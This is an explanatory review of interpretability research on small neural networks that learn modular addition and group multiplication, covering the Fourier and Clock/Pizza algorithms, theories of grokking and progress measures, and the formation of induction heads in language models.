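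Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training pairs, but it took around 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the others right, an example of grokking. The final test loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999998 for the right answer.

### Adding angles

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. If each number is a position on a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and full turns make no difference. The network uses several circles, each with its own frequency k. On each circle, consecutive numbers are separated by an angle w = 2πk/113, so the number a sits at angle wa. With k = 14, consecutive numbers are 14/113 of a turn apart.

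Nanda and colleagues call the algorithm Fourier multiplication. For each frequency, it has three steps:

1. The embedding turns the inputs into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights score each possible answer c:
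   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The third step is only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each possible answer c and the network can store them in its weights. The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c. The network then adds the scores from all its frequencies.

To add 50 + 80 at frequency 14, we first place 50 at 22/113 of a turn, since 14 × 50 = 700, which is six full turns of 113 plus 22. Similarly, 80 sits at 103/113. The angles add up to 125/113, or 12/113 after dropping a full turn, which is where 17 sits. The trigonometric identity gives the same result: 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, the cosine of 12/113 of a turn.

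The trained network relies on five key frequencies. If they all have equal weight, some of the scores are as follows (the totals use unrounded values):

| Frequency | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 25 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

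The table also shows why one frequency is not enough in practice. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, just short of a full turn. The same answer scores −0.99 at frequency 35, which almost cancels the 0.998. But 33 scores high at both frequencies, and frequency 52 is needed to lower its total. With all five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 33, which score 2.59 against 5 for the right answer. A network with only frequency 14 would have to multiply its cosine by about 1,600 to get the same lead.

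The real weights are unequal, and the signals for frequencies 42 and 52 are about one and a half times as strong as those for the other three.

### Where the multiplication happens

The second step needs products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), but a layer's weights can only add its inputs in fixed proportions. Attention can multiply inputs because each head scales what it copies from a position by an amount that depends on the tokens.

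Let A be the share of attention that a head at the equals sign pays to a. Almost all the rest, 1 − A, goes to b. Nanda and colleagues found that A is close to 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)), plus a similar term with sines, where α is a constant. If the head copies sin(wa) and sin(wb), its output is

A sin(wa) + (1 − A) sin(wb) = ½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) + (A − ½)(sin(wa) − sin(wb)).

If we ignore the sine term in A, the last product is α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))(sin(wa) − sin(wb)). Expanding it gives −α sin(w(a+b)), which the algorithm needs, plus terms that depend only on a or only on b.

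Only two of the four heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns, so their variations cancel and together they only strengthen the embeddings. The products for the other three frequencies must therefore come from the neurons. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' activations contain these products, but did not show how ReLU creates them.

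*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons can do this. In its construction, each neuron receives cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are random phase shifts. After the ReLU, the neuron contributes to the score of c in proportion to cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). A single neuron gives a poor approximation, but the average over many neurons approaches a positive multiple of cos(w(a+b−c)). The probability of a correct answer therefore tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. The proof does not show that Nanda and colleagues' network works this way.

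### Four lines of evidence

Waves over the numbers 0 to 112 can have 56 distinct frequencies, since k and 113 − k give the same cosine. The embedding has sizeable components at only six of them, and later parts of the network make significant use of only five. This small number is more informative than the presence of waves, because any function of these numbers can be written as a sum of waves. Attention patterns, neuron activations and logits are also periodic.

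The second line of evidence comes from the weight matrix that turns the 512 neuron activations into 113 logits. Its approximate rank is 10, out of a possible 113, with one direction for the cosine and one for the sine of each key frequency. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the size of the full matrix. Along each direction, a single wave in a + b explains 93% to 98% of the variation in the activations. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the 1.44 million logits across all inputs.

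Third, most individual neurons specialise in one frequency, which makes single neurons a sensible unit to explain in this network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula containing only sines and cosines of one frequency, and products of two of them, explains more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. The output weights show the same pattern. For example, the 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through waves of that frequency.

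Finally, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the computation:

| Change | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the activations | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so the network without the ten directions does worse than chance. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The improvements in loss are too small to matter in practice, because the original loss was already almost zero, but they show that the network does not need the parts the explanation leaves out.

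This evidence is far more complete than the evidence for any circuit in GPT-2 small. But the ablations show which waves reach the output more clearly than how the neurons produced them, and researchers have since disagreed about that step.

### The same task with other frequencies

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks in the same way, changing only the random starting weights. All four used the algorithm, but their key frequencies differed. Each had three or four, and one used 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

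They also varied the number of layers, the amount of training data and the prime number. Every network that generalised after training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, used some version of the algorithm, but the description fitted some of them less well. A network trained on 80% of the pairs had only two key frequencies, and the predicted cosines explained 64% of the variation in its logits.

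### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change to the architecture can lead a network to learn a different algorithm. They studied addition modulo 59 and called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock. In some networks they fixed the attention to be the same for every input, which stops the heads from multiplying. These networks still learned the task, using an algorithm they named the Pizza.

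The Pizza algorithm also starts with two points on a circle, but it takes their average instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The part in brackets depends only on a + b, so all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The factor in front can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the other side of the centre, so the network has to treat both ends of the line alike. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons provide because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Absolute values also double the angle, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The final score is roughly

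|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The Clock's score does not have the first factor. With the five frequencies from the earlier example and equal weights, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 5 for every pair. The Pizza gives it 5 for 65 + 65 but only 3.88 for 50 + 80, although both sums are 17 modulo 113. The Pizza works worst when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint does not distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Using several circles reduces the problem.

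In one network with fixed attention, the correct answer's logit depended strongly on a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. They then trained networks with attention between fixed and fully learned. As attention became more flexible from one network to the next, the learned algorithm changed sharply from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, this change occurred at more flexible attention.

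Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, and the share was 6% to 12% for those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, which seems too strong given these figures.

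### Whether the two algorithms really differ

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks are nearly the same. They looked at what enters each neuron before the ReLU, and modelled it as cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), as in the construction above. If the two phases are equal, this becomes

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) sin φ.

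All neurons of that frequency then receive a and b only as the sum of their two points on the circle, which is how the Pizza algorithm begins. Across hundreds of trained networks, the phases were usually equal or close, whether the attention was fixed or learned. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded and analyzed one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks. For one frequency, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed the same disc as in a Pizza network.

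They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur naturally. Their evidence better supports the claim that the two kinds of network are closely similar. Their statistical tests still separated the two kinds, and the difference was very large on one of the measures Zhong and colleagues had designed. In networks with learned attention, a few neurons also received a wave in a + b directly, so attention had already done some of the multiplying.

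The result is compatible with most of what Nanda and colleagues measured. They fitted formulas to the neurons' activations after the ReLU, which can create products even from inputs that are only sums. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives another reason to think that the ReLU creates the products. Its two-layer networks still added perfectly when the researchers trained them with ReLU and then replaced it with many other functions. Success depended on the function's even part, the part that is the same for x and −x. For ReLU, that part is |x|/2, which is the operation the Pizza algorithm needs.

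### Beyond addition

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, where every combination can be undone. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Its rule is to apply one reordering after the other, and the result usually depends on which is applied first.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the rotation algorithm to groups in general. The extended algorithm uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab, or ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). It scores each answer c by the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the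 original algorithm is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups and reported that all the networks used this algorithm. In their main S₅ network, two representations explained 85% of the variation in the logits. But when they trained 50 networks on S₅ with different starting weights, the networks varied in which representations they used and how many. Chughtai and colleagues see this as support for weak universality, in which networks use the same family of mechanisms, but not for strong universality, in which they learn the same features every time.

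Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with S₅ but concluded instead that the networks sort reorderings into classes called cosets. The networks then compute which classes contain the answer, without multiplying any matrices.

The simplest example involves even and odd reorderings, which take an even or odd number of swaps. One neuron receives +1 if the first reordering is even and −1 if it is odd, plus −1 if the second is even and +1 if it is odd. When both are even or both are odd, the inputs cancel, and the combined reordering is even. When the first is even and the second is odd, the inputs add up to 2 and the neuron fires. When the first is odd and the second is even, they add up to −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Other neurons use finer classes, such as all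 reorderings that put a particular object in a particular position, and enough of these classes together identify a single reordering.

If this account is right, the neurons only need to detect whether their inputs cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should then help, because each neuron would respond to both positive and negative mismatches. Across 128 networks, the replacement lowered the average loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Also as predicted, reversing the sign of one input reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%.

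Stander and colleagues say that most of the evidence for the matrix algorithm fits their account equally well. For instance, the trace correlates with the number of cosets that c shares with the right answer, so the logits can match the matrix formula even if the network never multiplies matrices. They could not reproduce the rest of the evidence. The absolute-value test is convincing because the loss falls, which the matrix algorithm gives no reason to expect.

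### One abstract algorithm

If networks that add also use something like cosets, a single description could cover both tasks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose one based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, a whole number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and 13, because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two factors have no common divisor greater than 1. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number to a coset, and only one number is in both cosets.

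This does not work exactly for 113, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore use approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one frequency's circle. The neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25 on the circle for frequency 14, and 59 and 88 on the circle for frequency 35. A group of neurons at each frequency indicates roughly where the answer lies on that frequency's circle. When the answer is 17, it is the only number that fits well on all the circles.

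The proposal also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose a network has m random frequencies with equal weights. McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies are enough for at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of n, and squaring the modulus roughly doubles it. In networks trained on a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies did grow approximately logarithmically.

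Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an important exception, because they learn about n/2 frequencies, which is nearly all of them. Adding either a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

Their description covers Clock, Pizza and coset networks partly because it leaves out how a network computes its waves, the point on which the earlier studies disagreed. It is still testable, because a network whose neurons fired on scattered sets of numbers would contradict it. They only conjecture that it extends to all groups. They tested modular addition themselves and relied on Stander and colleagues for reorderings, so the question remains open for the groups in between.

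### Predicting the next network

Nanda and colleagues' account suggests that another small transformer trained on modular addition will probably use waves of a few frequencies and produce logits close to a weighted sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) terms. The account does not predict which frequencies the model will use or exactly how many, and Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that its embeddings may not form circles.

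Some of this structure also appears in other settings. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a model trained on a broader arithmetic task that includes modular addition. The inputs to one of the model's neurons almost perfectly matched a wave of frequency 11 that Gromov had derived for networks trained on addition alone. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each neuron settled on a single frequency in networks that add pairs of remainders, such as one modulo 3 and one modulo 5. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that training does not guarantee this outcome when a network has only one neuron.

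The disagreements are a reason for caution in work on larger models. Researchers had every weight of these networks and could run every possible input, but they reached different conclusions about how the neurons combine a and b. Removing frequencies from the logits could not distinguish Clock from Pizza, because both end with waves in a + b − c. Stander and colleagues made progress by finding an experiment where their account predicted a result that the other did not. Researchers studying a language model can try only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, and often have just one explanation to test.

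## Measuring how the addition algorithm forms during training

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps but showed little sign of generalising until about step 100,000. It needed nearly a million steps to do as well on the other half of the table. They called this late generalisation grokking. It came even later with less training data. When 25–30% of the table for combining reorderings of five objects was used for training, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

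The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 shows a shorter version of the same pattern, with test accuracy jumping after about 10,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which here is also one update of the weights. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the network learned the algorithm suddenly around epoch 10,000 or had been learning it all along.

### Restricted and excluded loss

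Nanda and colleagues looked for the finished network's five key frequencies at earlier checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they wrote the logits as a sum of waves in the two inputs, deleted some of the waves, and recomputed the loss.

Restricted loss is the loss when only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies are kept. It measures how well the network would do using only the algorithm. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. It measures how well the network does on those pairs without the algorithm.

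A memorised table of answers should be spread over many frequencies, so deleting five of them should do little harm. The two measures should therefore move in opposite directions as the algorithm replaces memorisation:

| What the network relies on | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers only | low | high | high | low |
| A mixture of both | low | high | falling | rising |
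| The algorithm only | low | low | low | high |

Training loss is low in every row, and test loss does not distinguish the first two rows, so neither loss would show that a network had begun to switch.

### The three phases

Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases, with boundaries at the points where the curves bend:

| Measure | Memorisation, epochs 0–1,400 | Circuit formation, epochs 1,400–9,400 | Cleanup, epochs 9,400–14,000 |
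|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |

The most informative change is the rise in excluded loss during circuit formation. The network's loss on the training pairs hardly changes in these 8,000 epochs, but its answers start to depend on the key frequencies.

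Two other measurements fit this account. The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. The Gini coefficient, which is high when a few frequencies hold most of the strength in a weight matrix, rises sharply during cleanup as the other frequencies disappear.

Four more runs, with different random starting weights, went through the same phases. All five had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between runs.

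### Why the jump comes after the algorithm has formed

During circuit formation, the algorithm and the memorised answers both contribute to the logits. On a pair the network has never seen, the memorised part is noise. Suppose the algorithm puts the right answer's logit 4 above a wrong answer's, but the noise adds 6 to the wrong one, leaving it 2 higher. If further training raises the algorithm's contribution to 7 and cuts the noise to 3, the right answer's logit is 4 higher, and the loss over these two answers falls from 2.13 to 0.02. Both contributions can change gradually and still produce a sudden jump in accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which logit is largest.

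Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing the noise and keeping only the key frequencies. Accuracy at the intermediate checkpoints improved, so the network could have generalised earlier without the other frequencies.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, found a similar delay without relying on key frequencies. They trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. At intervals they fitted new output weights to the training pairs, but never put them into the network. The refitted version reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. The hidden neurons were therefore already useful while the network's own output weights still gave wrong answers. During the period they studied, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90% while the training loss varied by less than 8%. Their training method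 takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, which makes it easier for the weights to keep moving while the loss is flat. They also proved that this can happen, but only from specially constructed starting weights.

Leftover memorisation explains why grokking is delayed better than it explains why it is sudden. Nanda and colleagues also trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new random examples at every step. Memorising examples doesn't help when they almost never repeat, yet the loss still fell in abrupt steps as the network learned the separate digits of the answer. Training and test loss stayed close to each other, so this was not grokking. When Nanda and colleagues limited the data to 700 examples, the two losses separated and the network grokked.

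They suggest that the change is abrupt because the parts of an algorithm are useful only in combination. While every part is weak, improving one barely lowers the loss. As the parts get stronger, each makes the others more useful, and learning speeds up. This is plausible, but they present it as speculation.

### The evidence for weight decay

Weight decay penalises large weights, so a network whose training loss is almost zero can improve mainly by producing similar logits with smaller weights. Weight decay will therefore favour the algorithm if it needs smaller weights than a memorised table.

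The fall in the squared weights is consistent with this but could have another cause. Nanda and colleagues found better evidence by changing the weight decay. Without weight decay, the network did not grok and its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the algorithm did not form. Weaker weight decay slowed grokking. For addition modulo 53, the networks never generalised with the original weight decay but did when it was five times as strong. This modulus gives far fewer pairs to memorise, so memorising them probably takes smaller weights.

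Other ways of discouraging complicated solutions had mixed results. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, led to grokking at two of the three strengths tested, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did.

These results show that weight decay or a substitute was necessary in this setup, but not in every setup. The million-step example from Power and colleagues used no weight decay. They did find that weight decay helped more than any other change they tried, and that it more than halved the data needed compared with most of the others.

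### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned the argument about weight decay into a theory with testable predictions. Training with weight decay minimises

cross-entropy loss + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. Grokking should occur if a generalising circuit exists, is more efficient than memorisation, and is slower to learn. The network then memorises first and later shifts its weight to the generalising circuit.

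A generalising circuit doesn't need to change when the training set grows, but memorisation has to store every new example. Memorisation should therefore become less efficient as the dataset grows, and below some critical dataset size it should be more efficient than generalisation. The researchers measured this for addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that nearly all of their output came from the Fourier algorithm. To produce logits of a given size, memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while generalising networks did not.

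The theory also predicts that a network can lose an ability it has already acquired. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tested, as the theory predicted. This supports the theory more than the loss of accuracy alone, some of which ordinary forgetting could explain.

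Near the threshold, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and the network might settle on a mixture. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with partial test accuracy, one of them at 83%, long after the network had memorised the training data. The theory predicts only that this could happen, so the result is weaker evidence for it than ungrokking.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete because grokking can also happen without weight decay. They speculate that gradient descent itself is weakly biased toward efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this bias.

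### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation that does not need weight decay. A network f with weights w can begin training in a "lazy" regime, where its output on an input x is close to

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient at the starting weights w₀ acts as a fixed set of features, and training only chooses how much of each to use. This can be enough to fit the training data, but if the starting features don't suit the task well, the network will generalise only after it leaves this regime and learns new ones.

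One way to test the theory is to multiply the network's output by a number α, which changes how far the weights must move to fit the data. At α = 100, the underlying function has to change only a hundredth as much to produce the same change in the output, so the network can fit the data while its features stay almost the same. A large α should therefore lengthen the delay, and a small one should remove it. Kumar and colleagues ran this test on the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, and at α = 0.15 the delay almost disappeared.

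They also trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Test loss still fell late even though the weights grew during training, which contradicts the claim that grokking always requires shrinking weights. But this network trained on 90% of all pairs, so the setup is quite different from a transformer trained on 30%.

An earlier theory focused on the size of the starting weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) found in *Omnigrok* that training loss is low for any sufficiently large weights, but test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data at once, but its weights have to shrink before it generalises. They used this effect to produce grokking on images, language and molecules. Kumar and colleagues argue in reply that large starting weights matter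 because they make a network lazy. As evidence, they removed the delay on images of handwritten digits by lowering α without changing the size of the starting weights.

Circuit efficiency and the move to feature learning are compatible. Circuit efficiency explains why the generalising solution eventually dominates, while the lazy regime explains why it starts late. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines them in a formal analysis with two phases. The network first approaches the lazy solution quickly, then drifts more slowly towards a solution with learned features. Weight decay can trigger or speed up the second phase.

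### Optimiser instability

Thilak and colleagues proposed in 2022 that grokking comes from instability in optimisers that adapt their step sizes, such as Adam. They described "slingshots", in which training briefly becomes unstable and the weights grow rapidly, which may move the network towards a better solution. Nanda and colleagues saw slingshots in their two-layer transformers and could produce them in a one-layer transformer by computing the loss less precisely, but many of their one-layer networks grokked without slingshots. Kumar and colleagues also saw grokking in networks trained with plain gradient descent, which doesn't adapt its step sizes. Slingshots therefore can't be the general cause of grokking, though they may still help when there is no weight decay.

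Grokking may not have a single general cause. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which have no circuits of the kind that Varma and colleagues describe. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve mathematically and finds that different mechanisms can produce similar learning curves. A delayed rise in test accuracy is therefore weak evidence for any one theory. The ungrokking threshold and the effect of α are stronger evidence because the respective theories predicted them in advance.

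### How starting weights choose the frequencies

None of these theories explains why different runs end up with different key frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the difference to the random starting weights, through what it calls a lottery-ticket mechanism.

They studied networks with one hidden layer. A neuron's input weights, one for each number, start as a random mixture of waves at every frequency, and so do its output weights. At a given frequency, let α and β now be the strengths of the input and output waves, and φ and ψ their phases. If the neuron squares its input, it turns cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) into several terms, including a wave in a + b with phase 2φ. The output wave fits this best when ψ = 2φ, so the misalignment is D = 2φ − ψ. Early in training, when all weights are small, the three quantities change at these rates:

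- α: 2p · α · β · cos D
- β: p · α² · cos D
- D: −p · (4β − α²/β) · sin D

Each frequency in each neuron develops independently of the others. Suppose two frequencies start with equal strengths, one with a misalignment of 0.2 radians and the other with 1.2. Since cos 0.2 = 0.98 and cos 1.2 = 0.36, the first initially grows 2.7 times as fast. Its growth also speeds up as it gets stronger and better aligned, so it soon dominates the neuron.

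The researchers proved that, when all frequencies start with equal strength, the one with the smallest misalignment becomes dominant with high probability. The proof covers the early training of a network that uses squaring instead of ReLU as its activation function, starts with very small weights, and trains on every possible pair by an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent. For ReLU, they proved only that a neuron with one dominant frequency is also pushed towards multiples of that frequency, with a strength that falls off roughly as 1/r² for the r-th multiple.

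*Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects that theories of this kind assume that waves matter by writing the weights as waves from the start. The objection is only partly fair, since any set of weights can be written that way. But this doesn't explain why the frequencies should develop independently, which the paper tries to derive from the data.

The theorems do not cover grokking, because they assume the network trains on every pair, which leaves no unseen pairs. The study's account of grokking comes from experiments that trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23 with strong weight decay. By the end of memorisation, individual neurons had begun to show a dominant frequency, along with noise at other frequencies. Weight decay then removed much of the noise while the weights as a whole were still growing, and test loss fell sharply. In a final, much slower stage, the weights shrank and test accuracy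 rose towards 100%.

In the transformer, by contrast, the key frequencies played no part during memorisation, and the weights were already shrinking while the algorithm formed. The difference may be due to the larger share of training data. Both studies still attribute the cleanup to weight decay.

The lottery also explains only which frequency wins within a neuron. The neurons in the 2026 networks together cover all 11 possible frequencies, and the proof doesn't explain why the transformer kept so few.

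### Progress measures for other arithmetic

Nanda and colleagues had to know the finished network's key frequencies before they could compute restricted and excluded loss. To partly avoid this, they excluded each of the 56 frequencies in turn and took the highest loss. The resulting curves were broadly similar. This version can be used before training is finished, but it still assumes the network will solve the task with a few waves.

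That assumption fails even for multiplication. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. After learning multiplication, the networks used all frequencies about equally, mostly as cosines. They therefore introduced two measures. Fourier frequency density is the share of sine and cosine components that are more than half as strong as the strongest one, and it falls as a network learns addition. Fourier coefficient ratio is the weaker of the sine and cosine components at each frequency divided by the stronger, and its average falls as a network learns multiplication. Someone who tracked only frequency density could miss progress on multiplication.

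The pattern for multiplication may partly reflect the order of the numbers. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime is the same as adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. A network could use a single wave over the exponents, but with the numbers in their usual order, that wave would be spread evenly over all the frequencies, and a Fourier analysis would make a simple algorithm look complicated.

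Furuta and colleagues found mixtures of the addition and multiplication patterns in many polynomials, but no clear pattern in the difficult ones that do not factorise. Embeddings from a network that had learned addition sped up the learning of subtraction, and vice versa, but swapping embeddings between either of these tasks and multiplication made learning harder.

### Predicting when the jump will come

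A progress measure that rises before the jump could in principle serve as a warning. Nanda and colleagues say theirs cannot predict when the jump will happen, because they have no theory of how far a measure must move before the network generalises.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) describes a signal of upcoming grokking that can be measured without knowing the algorithm. During training on modular arithmetic, the weights moved mostly along one direction. The curvature of the loss in other directions (how quickly its slope changes) rose steeply 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised. Blocking movement in those directions prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not make it happen sooner.

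Warnings like this are useful only if they rarely occur in networks that never generalise. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on 466 training runs with modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. On digits, a forecast that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, with no false alarms from networks that had learned the wrong structure. But the warning time collapsed when Howe held the weights at a size at which networks do not normally generalise. Thresholds fitted to one task also did not work on the other.

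Howe also included arithmetic networks that had formed the right structure but were blocked from generalising. No forecasting method could then keep false alarms to 5%, because the blocked networks showed more signs of progress than successful ones did before their jump.

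## Following mechanisms through the training of language models

Researchers can follow a mechanism through a language model's training only if it is simple enough to look for at every checkpoint. The best example so far is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains the tokens "plum seven river" and, some way further on, "plum" again. An induction head raises the score of "seven", with help from a head in an earlier layer:

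1. The earlier head, a previous-token head, copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "seven" now carries the information that "plum" came just before it.
2. At the second "plum", the induction head looks for a position that carries this information, and attends to "seven".
3. The induction head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The rule works for any tokens, so researchers can test for it with random sequences that were not in the model's training data. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot implement it, because the second head needs the first head's output.

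### A jump early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They also measured in-context learning, defined as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the later position.

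Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a small bump. The models got better at predicting repeated text and worse at predicting text that departed from an earlier pattern. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, they became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The timing alone is weak evidence that induction heads caused the jump. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might learn a general ability to combine heads across layers at this point, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. They also had only 15 checkpoints for their large models.

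They therefore changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix a token's key vector with the previous token's:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own mixing weight s, between 0 and 1. The mixing replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This is much better evidence than the timing, because making induction easier moved the jump in in-context learning.

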